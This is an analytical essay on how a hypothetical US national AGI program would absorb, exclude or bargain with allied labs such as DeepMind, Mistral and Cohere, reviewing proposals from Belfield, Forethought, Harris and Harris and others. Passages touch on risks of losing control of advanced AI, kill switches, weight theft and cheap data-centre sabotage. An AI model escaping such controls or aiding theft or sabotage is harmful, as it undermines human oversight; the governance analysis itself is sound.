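# What would happen to allied countries' frontier AI labs under a US national AGI program

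## What a US national AGI program would be and which allied labs it would affect

A US national AGI program would be a single project, owned or directed by the US government, that took over development of the most advanced AI from separate American companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. There was no public sign of such a program as of early December 2026, so every claim about its effects is conditional.

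Suppose Washington created a national AGI program and merged OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI work into it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit, is based in London, and many of its staff are not American. The program would have to take them in, leave them out or split the unit, and the British government would have views on each option. France, Canada and Japan also have AI developers, which have no American parent company that the program could absorb. People who write about this expect or recommend four outcomes: the allies join the program, Washington shuts them out, they build their own program, or they stay outside and buy access to American systems.

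### How much control a government can take

A government can become deeply involved in an AI company's affairs without merging it with anything. The mildest step is review, in which the developer gives officials a new model to test before release. Officials could stop the release under a licensing scheme, but can do little more than complain under a voluntary one. Either way, the company and its rivals each keep ownership of their own models.

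Shareholding goes further, but how much further depends on the type of share. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions two types that advocates have proposed. Non-voting public shares would pass some of the profits to citizens, and golden shares would give the government a veto when public safety is under threat. With a golden share in each of three companies, the government could restrain all three, but they would remain separate companies.

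Under directed contracts, the government pays a company to build what it specifies, or uses its legal powers to put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. The United States has had the power to prioritize its orders this way since the Defense Production Act of 1950. The company may still use its remaining capacity to train anything else it chooses.

A public-private partnership is a project that governments fund and steer and companies carry out for profit. From this point on, a merger becomes a real possibility. The partnership could give each of five firms a separate contract, or it could put their best researchers, their chips and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in one facility under one director. Only the single facility would be a national AGI program in the sense used above.

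Full nationalisation means the state takes ownership of the companies or of their AI divisions. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this "hard" nationalisation and uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Even hard nationalisation doesn't require merging the labs. The US government owns two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it set up Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. A merger may well matter more to an ally than state ownership, because a French ministry that can now use competing offers from OpenAI and Google to get better terms would have only the merged lab to negotiate with.

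### How far Washington had gone by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known US government action had merged two AI companies, though several have names that suggest they did.

The best-known official call for a national program came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, the Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The specific measures were more modest than that label suggests. They were authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies those companies need. These measures amount to directed contracts on a very large scale, and would not require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop competing.

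The Genesis Mission has also been compared to the Manhattan Project. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it as a shared platform of computing and AI tools for scientific research. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners have contributed a further $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the program chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. The teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets rights to use them. The partners remain separate, so a company can give Genesis access to a model and still own it. Funding is also limited. Both chambers of Congress turned down a White House request for $1.2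 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped Genesis work across three offices at roughly $468 million. Training frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given date, which only a few developers can build) would cost far more than that.

*Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes two AI directives that Trump signed in the first week of June 2026. On 21 May he was hours from signing a near-identical version of the first, but he cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American labs against China. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. If a few phone calls can weaken a review period, the companies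 would presumably fight much harder against a merger. The second directive, signed on 5 June, is a framework for getting commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, which makes the government a bigger customer of several firms.

Discussion has gone furthest on government shareholding. On 5 June Trump also told reporters that his team would look into AI companies giving the public an ownership stake. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reported to have discussed offering the government 5% of his company and to want other leading AI firms to put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). In an interview with TIME around 1 October, Trump flatly rejected nationalising the leading labs, according to TGCOM24's Italian news report *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. He was open to taking stakes in OpenAI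 and Anthropic, and *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "I might. Maybe I could do that". In November he talked about Nvidia in much the same way, without making a decision. There is a precedent in the chip industry, where the government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 and Intel has remained a separate company.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more than that. He has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. He presents it as a way to share the wealth, but a government that held and voted half of each company's shares would have real leverage to combine them. This makes it the only concrete proposal from 2026 that could plausibly end in a merger. Buntz lists the targets as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but not Google, so on that description the bill would not affect DeepMind. Engadget's *DOJ just launched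 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to new Democratic majorities in Congress. Sanders sits with the Democrats, so the November elections may have improved the bill's chances of a hearing, though Trump could still veto it.

The White House Accord of 29 September is lighter than any of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards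 in place by 31 January 2027. All six companies are American, but through Google the accord presumably reaches models that people in London help to build.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is a committee, though it sounds the most like a national program. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*) and won't operate as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle the technology, and its first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its recommendations when the window closes, around 12 February 2027, could change the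 situation. Clayton's remark that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief*) is the usual premise of arguments both for a national program and for leaving the companies alone.

Meanwhile, the administration was pushing AI sales to foreign buyers. In mid-November it planned to name more than two dozen American firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions". Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, describes an export scheme, rather than industrial consolidation, that would bundle American chips and models into packages for foreign governments and companies. A state that sells its AI abroad has some incentive not to lock its allies out, but the June 2026 cutoff of foreign users is a reason not to rely too heavily on it.

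Calls for outright nationalisation come from outside the administration, from people who agree on little else. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs can't be left in charge of it. Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he didn't think it very likely on the current path. Futurism paired his remark with one from Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, who told his peers to expect nationalisation if they took everyone's office jobs and snubbed the military. Thierer objects that officials would end up choosing which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get built, and argues that broad taxes or general regulation could address the same worries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the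 AI industry, raises an objection more directly relevant to allies. He predicts that nobody abroad will trust an American AI company that the US government partly owns, and compares this to how Americans treat Huawei. He offers no sales figures, but if he is right, even a minority stake would send foreign customers to the allied labs.

### The allied labs

An allied lab is an AI developer whose main research staff or headquarters is in a US ally, whoever owns it.

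Unlike the other allied labs, Google DeepMind has an American owner. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a Google research group in California. The combined unit builds AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Gemini models, which compete directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Which government could command its London staff is a separate legal question.

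Mistral AI is an independent company in Paris, started in 2023 by three researchers from DeepMind and Meta. Its owners are its founders and private investors, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. It builds language models and publishes the weights of many of them for anyone to download and run. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told Buntz that European companies and governments might come to prefer a domestic supplier, but Mistral was the only "European champion" he could name.

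Cohere is based in Toronto and owned by its founders and private investors. One founder, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Cohere sells models to businesses and governments, often to run on the customer's own servers.

Japan has several smaller efforts. Former Google researchers co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023. It has private investors and is best known for combining existing models into new ones and for a system that automates parts of scientific research. Preferred Networks is a private Tokyo company founded in 2014, and its shareholders include Toyota. It trains a family of language models called PLaMo and designs its own AI chips.

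SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, trains Japanese-language models through a subsidiary, SB Intuitions. SoftBank is also one of the largest shareholders in OpenAI, so a merger of the American companies would include one that is partly Japanese-owned.

### Absorption, exclusion and separate power centres

Absorption means that an allied lab's staff, technology or computing capacity becomes part of the US program, by invitation or compulsion. For example, the program would absorb part of DeepMind if it took Gemini's weights but left the London researchers behind, or if it hired those researchers and closed their office.

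Exclusion means that an allied lab and its government have no part in the program and no access to the program's best systems. A lab that stays outside the program but can buy access fits neither term. It is a customer whose access lasts only as long as the US government is willing to sell.

A power centre is a body that can train frontier AI and decide its use without another body's permission. A lab excluded from the US program might not be one, because it might lack the money or chips to keep up, or be able to do so only with hardware that Washington could withhold. DeepMind isn't a separate power centre today either, because Google decides what happens to its models.

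The labs differ in ownership and strength, so a single American decision could affect each of them differently. The program might absorb DeepMind through its parent company and exclude Mistral, which would then either continue with French and European backing or fall behind. Cohere might be invited to join, or it might gradually lose its engineers to the program. SoftBank could be paid for its OpenAI shares while its model developers in Tokyo are shut out.

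## The case for a US-led program that includes allies

Supporters of an allied program want the United States to invite allied labs and their governments to join. They argue mainly that this would serve American interests, because allies would bring money, chips and researchers, and a coalition would alarm China less than a purely American effort. In return, allies would be able to use the resulting systems and have some influence over them. The proposals differ most on how much influence allies would have, and the case for an allied program is weakest on this point.

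### Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would upend the military balance within years, that startups can't stop Chinese spies from stealing it, and that no chief executive should command it. The project might be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, with the Pentagon dealing with the companies much as it deals with Boeing, so it wouldn't necessarily involve formal nationalisation. He expects Western labs to more or less "voluntarily" agree to merge into it. His quotation marks suggest that a lab would find it hard to refuse, and the word "Western" leaves room for labs outside the United States.

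He is much surer about the project than about whether Washington can rally a coalition of allies, which he treats as an open question. He would include "the UK (Deepmind)", Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO and other core democracies for their industrial base. France and Canada qualify only as NATO members, so their labs, Mistral and Cohere, don't seem to be a reason for including them.

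His wording implies that Britain would contribute DeepMind, but a US program that absorbed Google's AI work would already have a claim to the Gemini models. Britain could add only what Google doesn't own, such as the British government's cooperation and the London staff's willingness to keep working.

Aschenbrenner's historical model for including allies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. He expects a united effort to have more talent and resources, control the whole chip supply chain and coordinate better on safety. He also expects allies to provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence, but he doesn't explain how, and the rest of his plan would give them little power to do so. He wants the trillions of dollars of new computing clusters built in the United States. A core team of a few hundred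 researchers would move to a secure site, under extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. A DeepMind researcher from London could join that team, but the British government would not have the clusters and would, in practice, lose access to the researcher.

The alliance would offer countries outside it, including some that aren't democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In exchange, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects of their own.

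### Belfield's public-private partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives a much fuller plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). (The IAEA is the international nuclear inspectorate, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) He proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would train frontier models up to and including AGI. Its members could include the UK, EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. He suggests including companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, which would bring in its subsidiary Google DeepMind. The only companies he suggests from allied countries are TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the most advanced chips, and ASML. He doesn't name Mistral, Cohere or the Japanese labs, though he offers the list only as examples.

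Belfield's first argument is cost. He assumes that better models will keep needing far more compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did. It would need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest companies might be able to afford that, but they would be risking their entire business. Several governments could share the debt, and private investors already want to put in tens of billions. Belfield concedes that the idea loses much of its appeal if scaling stops working or if better algorithms make frontier training cheap.

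The allies also have things that the United States needs. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea dominate the middle of the chip supply chain. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity. Belfield therefore counts France as a source of electricity and does not mention Mistral. But Belfield would put the training clusters in the United States for security, so France could use its electricity only to run finished models at home.

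Belfield also argues that a coalition of countries that jointly control the chip supply would have a clear lead over China, and so less reason to cut corners on safety. Members would have to share evidence and debate it before acting. China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to secretly recruit several allies and companies for one. Members would also need to tell each other when a training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of that information with China as reassurance.

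Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| What is ranked | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety from accidents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Avoiding a race | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding armed conflict | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Resistance to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Security against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
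| Feasibility | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The allied project ranks first on five properties, second on security and last on feasibility. It ranks below a national project on security because involving more countries means more people could leak or steal secrets. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British citizen who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he says the field has no consensus on them. I'd be wary of adding up the columns, because feasibility is a different kind of property from the other six. A project has to happen before it can be safe or legitimate. The allied project's high marks also depend on allies taking a real part in decisions. Belfield rates it as safer and less open to misuse partly because it includes "several decision-makers", but he expects the US government to make the decisions. If the US only informs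 allies of those decisions, the allied project's ratings should be much closer to the national project's.

### How the partnership would absorb other labs

Belfield proposes building the partnership in five phases. In the first, governments would agree on a pilot project's structure, funding, companies and location. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the governments would commit to buying the next one. In the second phase, the partnership would build its cluster, train a frontier model and give members access to it. If that went well, it would spend more on each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years, so no government would have to commit the full sum at the outset.

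In Phase 4, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield would do this through priority access to chips, without banning anyone from training a frontier model. For a set period, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Once the partnership had trained its model and moved on to newer chips, it could pass the old ones to licensed organisations in member countries.

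If Mistral were still independent by then, it could join the partnership, train models below the frontier, or build products on the partnership's model. It could legally refuse to join, but it would probably lose any chance of competing at the frontier, so it would be under pressure to join without being forced to.

Belfield acknowledges that Phase 4 would concentrate power. It would cut the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and he expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how people build AI. He wants strong oversight and gives Congress and the courts as examples. He doesn't mention allied parliaments, although allied countries' labs would have been absorbed into the project too.

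In the final phase, the partnership would negotiate with adversaries. China wouldn't join, because of the risk of espionage, but the partnership could host monitoring and inspections like those in arms control treaties.

### Unequal membership and access to the model

Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter program. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including the UK, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the costs. Membership has three tiers, which reflect how much a country pays, how much technology it receives, which subcontracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. The US government gets first access and the largest defence benefit. Belfield admits the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

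Under this model, Britain might pay for a high tier and get each new AI system soon after the US government does, while Canada might pay less and wait longer. Cohere might bid for a subcontract. Washington can also revoke membership. It removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish firms were making parts for the plane.

An ally that receives an F-35 has the aircraft itself, but it might get only remote access to a trained AI model. The partnership could keep the model on its own servers and let users in member countries reach it over the internet. Or it could send the model weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. Belfield compares this second option to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody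 copied the weights or retrained the model to do something dangerous.

Under central access, Mistral would be just another customer. With a licence to the weights, it could run and adapt a frontier model in France, though it still couldn't build the next one. After the June 2026 cutoff of foreign users, allied governments would presumably push hard for the weights. American security officials would presumably resist, because each additional copy gives spies another place to steal them.

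### Forethought's satellite consortium

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes giving allies votes in the program. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history.

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, but it chose to include partners before any of them had put real pressure on it. Kennedy's government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which an imposed American system would have spoiled. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that ignored poorer countries, and it needed foreign governments to agree to ground stations on their territory. The Europeans considered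 threatening to build a rival, realised that their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed an interim agreement on a shared satellite network. Votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%, and other rules ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Those three countries could supply that, so the Europeans alone couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

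In exchange for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped US votes at 40% and took management of the system away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. Intelsat had already achieved global coverage in 1969. This is decent evidence that Washington will share control of a strategically important technology when it sees a benefit. But it is only one case, and the military had its own classified satellites.

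Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The project's founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. France would not be a founder either, but it could buy in afterwards. Mistral couldn't join in its own right, because the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion.

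The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%, or just under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own shares but not vote them. With 52%, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, what values to train into it and which lab gets the development contract. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four allied founders could block a major decision the United States wanted.

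Without the rule about founders, the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, those shares would carry no votes, and the American 52% would be slightly more than two-thirds of the remaining votes. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions the two-thirds vote but not the founders' agreement, which is probably an oversight.

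Allied labs would have to accept tight limits. Members would ban any training run above 10^27 operations, about 50 times GPT-4 on Belfield's figures, unless the project approved it and could verify that the resulting model wouldn't meaningfully automate AI research. A non-member that broke the limit would lose its good standing and be shut out of all AI-related trade. France would therefore have to hold Mistral to the limit whether or not it joined, unless it stayed out and accepted the trade ban. DeepMind might do better, since Forethought mentions it as a possible contractor alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but the project would own whatever DeepMind built for it.

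### What would keep the United States in

A majority of the votes and half of the project's data centres would keep the United States in the lead. Forethought thinks the United States would also want to stay in the project for the funding, foreign researchers and priority access to advanced chips. Some American researchers who would refuse to work on a purely national project might join an international one.

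It also says that the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival program. Forethought admits that many of these threats are far outside what anyone would currently expect, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. It also thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders come to believe in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. But it considers it more likely that they will see AI as merely another technology like electricity or the internet.

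The hardest problem is that the United States could seize the project once it has AGI. To guard against this, Forethought proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States and giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them between the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

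I doubt that Washington would accept this. The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. In another footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

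### Whether absorption leaves allied governments any power

Belfield considers giving every member a veto, giving each country one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, and concludes that all of these risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the others. His plan also has no kill switches or split weights. If DeepMind's staff or Cohere's engineers were already inside the project, the British or Canadian government might have little power left.

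Belfield's reply uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice" and "exit". Allies would have a voice because they would negotiate terms before joining and could raise objections afterwards. They could also exit at any time, so the United States would need to keep most of them broadly satisfied. Belfield adds that allies might be able to start a joint project without the United States, although he regards this as very much second best.

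Threatening to leave would work fairly well for the Netherlands. The American chip supply depends on ASML's machines, which nobody else can currently replace, and the program would need new ones for each expansion, so the threat would stay credible for years. Britain and Canada would have less leverage because much of their contribution would be people. A government can stop shipping machines, but it can't order a researcher home from California, especially one who has a green card and knows secrets that the program wants to protect. It could bar its citizens from working there, but some would respond by changing citizenship.

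Leaving also becomes harder as the partnership grows. During the pilot, Britain could withdraw its money and still have a working lab in London. By the end of phase 4, that lab might have closed or moved, and the newest chips might be on sale only to the partnership. Belfield proposes sending the older chips to organisations in participating countries, so Britain could lose those too. Withdrawing would then leave Britain in much the same position as being excluded, and the US government would know that.

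An allied government would therefore have most of its bargaining power before its lab joined. It could insist on keeping a copy of the weights at home, a cluster outside the United States, or a guarantee that its lab could leave with its staff and technology. Each of these demands would make the deal less attractive to the United States. Forethought recommends that allies form a coalition before they start negotiating, much as the Europeans did over Intelsat. That could help Britain, France and Canada, but only if the countries with the most control over the chip supply were willing to use it on behalf of another country's lab. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be taking a serious risk by doing so, because they depend on the United States for their defence against China.

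## The case for an American-only program

The case for leaving allies out is that they would want concessions in return for joining, and those concessions would make the program harder to protect and slower to act, and would give away part of an advantage the United States could have kept.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) presents much of this case but does not argue for excluding allies entirely. Harris and Harris wrote the report for Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, after a year of research and more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers and others. They want superintelligence "built by, secured in, and controlled from America", but they also want to hire foreign researchers, work with allied governments on counterintelligence and share the benefits with allies. An ally could accept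 the exclusive American control they recommend and still gain something from the program.

### Fewer people and sites to protect

Much of what the program would need to keep secret is simple enough to remember. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Anyone who hears such an insight could leak it, and a joint program would have to brief allied ministers, officials and inspectors as well as American ones. The model weights are harder to steal, but a thief who got them would erase the program's lead in the main stage of training.

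Data centres are also vulnerable to attack. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion facility, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris blacked out the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They want the program to build new data centres in remote parts of the American interior because they doubt anyone can bring existing ones up to the necessary standard.

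Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that even spreading the cluster across several American states would leave the links between sites too exposed. That is hard to reconcile with Forethought's plan to put half of the data centres abroad, since links to Europe or Japan would presumably be more exposed still. Forethought could give each site separate work, but several countries would then have to guard parts of the program equally well.

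It's less clear how much security the program would gain by excluding allies. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Their evidence is mostly anonymous interviews, but if they are right, excluding Britain would remove a minor source of leaks from a program that already had much bigger ones.

The same problem appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario offered as a prediction and explicitly not as a recommendation. In January 2027, the only people who know the full capabilities of the newest model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. No allied officials know. In February, OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and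 the US AI Safety Institute. China then steals the weights using an insider's credentials, so excluding allied officials does not prevent the theft.

OpenBrain is still a private company at this point in the story, because the president has put off nationalising it on the advice of technology executives. OpenBrain could therefore exclude allied governments well before the US created a national program, simply by briefing only its own government.

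### A single chain of command

Harris and Harris argue that guards and firewalls can't protect the program on their own, and that it would also need to run offensive operations against spies and rival AI projects from the first day. If allies had a real say in the program, they might have to vote on whether to sabotage a Chinese data centre, and they would share the risk of retaliation. Some operations would fail if nine governments had to discuss them first. Under Forethought's voting rules, allies could also block the deployment of a model that the United States thought it urgently needed.

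Several leaders can share authority within a single chain of command. Harris and Harris start from the nuclear chain of command. Operators could make some narrow, urgent decisions themselves, but a major decision would need approval from several leaders, with separate responsibility for strategy, security and control of the AI. All of them would ultimately answer to elected American officials, and the design gives no foreign government a veto.

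A unified program might also be easier to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. For any centralised project, it suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training runs, and that both staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) also expect that halting American development would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. A board in Washington couldn't pause Mistral, though, and an American pause would give Mistral time to catch up.

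The obvious danger is that very few people could restrain whoever ran the program. In *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the project that develops superintelligence and could use the technology to make its own power permanent. Harris and Harris also warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and that secrecy would require the controlling group to stay small. They want whistleblower protections and checks set up before they are needed. Allied governments could help restrain the program's leaders because a president can't fire the British prime minister as he could an American official. Congress and the courts could provide some of the same restraint without giving another country a veto, if they had enough information about the program.

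### Foreign staff and foreign suppliers

An American-only program would still need many foreign researchers. A senior researcher at a leading US lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate, and some foreign-born researchers will have become US citizens, so a citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share than that. Even so, if the program applied a rule like the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals using two models to its own staff, it could lose many of the people it most needed.

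Nationality is also a poor predictor of the risk that worries Harris and Harris most. Their sources say the Chinese government pressures researchers, including some US citizens, through relatives and assets in China. A citizens-only rule would admit an American with close family in China but exclude a British researcher with no ties there, who would be less exposed to that pressure.

Harris and Harris would vet people individually instead. They propose making the clearance process faster and more thorough, and greatly expanding Limited Access Authorization, which helps US national laboratories hire foreigners. They accept that with strict vetting the program would lose some talent and its research would slow. Under this approach, the program could hire much of DeepMind's London staff without giving the British government a role.

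Foreign hardware is harder to replace or vet. Harris and Harris say that if the program relied on processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from SK Hynix in South Korea, the United States would in effect be responsible for defending both companies. Even minor parts are a concern, because another Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers. These small chips monitor a server even when it is switched off and could give an attacker deep access to it.

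Moving production to the United States would take years. According to an April 2025 estimate, TSMC's Arizona factory could make the silicon for about 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year if it made nothing else. But at the time, nearly all of TSMC's packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory, took place in Taiwan. A packaging plant planned for Arizona would open only in 2028, with about a tenth of the capacity TSMC was aiming for by then. The program would also need full-time teams from the Dutch company ASML to maintain its chip-printing machines, which would add to the Dutch government's leverage.

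Harris and Harris thought the United States probably already had enough chips if superintelligence arrived within about two years. Most of that period had passed by December 2026. If superintelligence takes much longer, the program will be under American command alone but will depend on allied factories for as long as it keeps expanding.

Harris and Harris are more convincing on money, which is Belfield's main reason for inviting allies. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of US federal discretionary spending, so Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They propose giving private investors a share of the profits from any models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. If investors accepted those terms, the program wouldn't need money from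 allied governments.

### Leaving allied labs alone or stopping them

In the milder form of exclusion, the program would share nothing with allied labs but otherwise leave them alone. Mistral could keep buying chips, hiring researchers and training models, much as Britain could continue its own nuclear research after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In the harsher form, the US government would also try to stop allied labs from reaching the frontier, by withholding chips or pressing allied governments to restrict the labs.

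The security argument supports only the milder form, because a lab in Paris that doesn't know the program's secrets can't leak them. The harsher form also depends on the claim that any second frontier developer, even a friendly one, is dangerous. For example, its models might be stolen or misused, or it might keep racing while the Americans paused.

Barnett and Scher describe roughly this kind of program. They say a successful US project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development, for instance by "absorbing friendly AI projects and blocking adversaries". They leave open whether the project would be purely domestic. To bring other countries in, Washington could offer resources and access to its AI, or threaten sanctions. Mistral would be in an awkward position if it refused to join, because it would be both friendly and unauthorised.

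Barnett and Scher think the US government will probably pursue a national project, but they consider it far too dangerous. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to powerful AI, but they rate the risks of war, losing control of the AI and permanent authoritarian rule as high. They would prefer countries to build the ability to halt frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it.

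Washington might be able to stop outside labs without passing a law against them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control how essential supplies are distributed and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The program could use these powers to take so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the government nationalised no companies. She notes that lawyers and officials dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

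Her example concerns American companies, but it would affect allied labs too. If Nvidia had to fill the program's orders first, Mistral and Cohere would have to wait for chips like its other customers, and labs that rented computing from American cloud companies could lose access to it. Unlike Belfield's partnership, an American-only program would have no obligation to pass its older chips on to allied countries afterwards. Chips already in allied countries would keep working, so the shortage would mainly hurt labs when they needed to expand.

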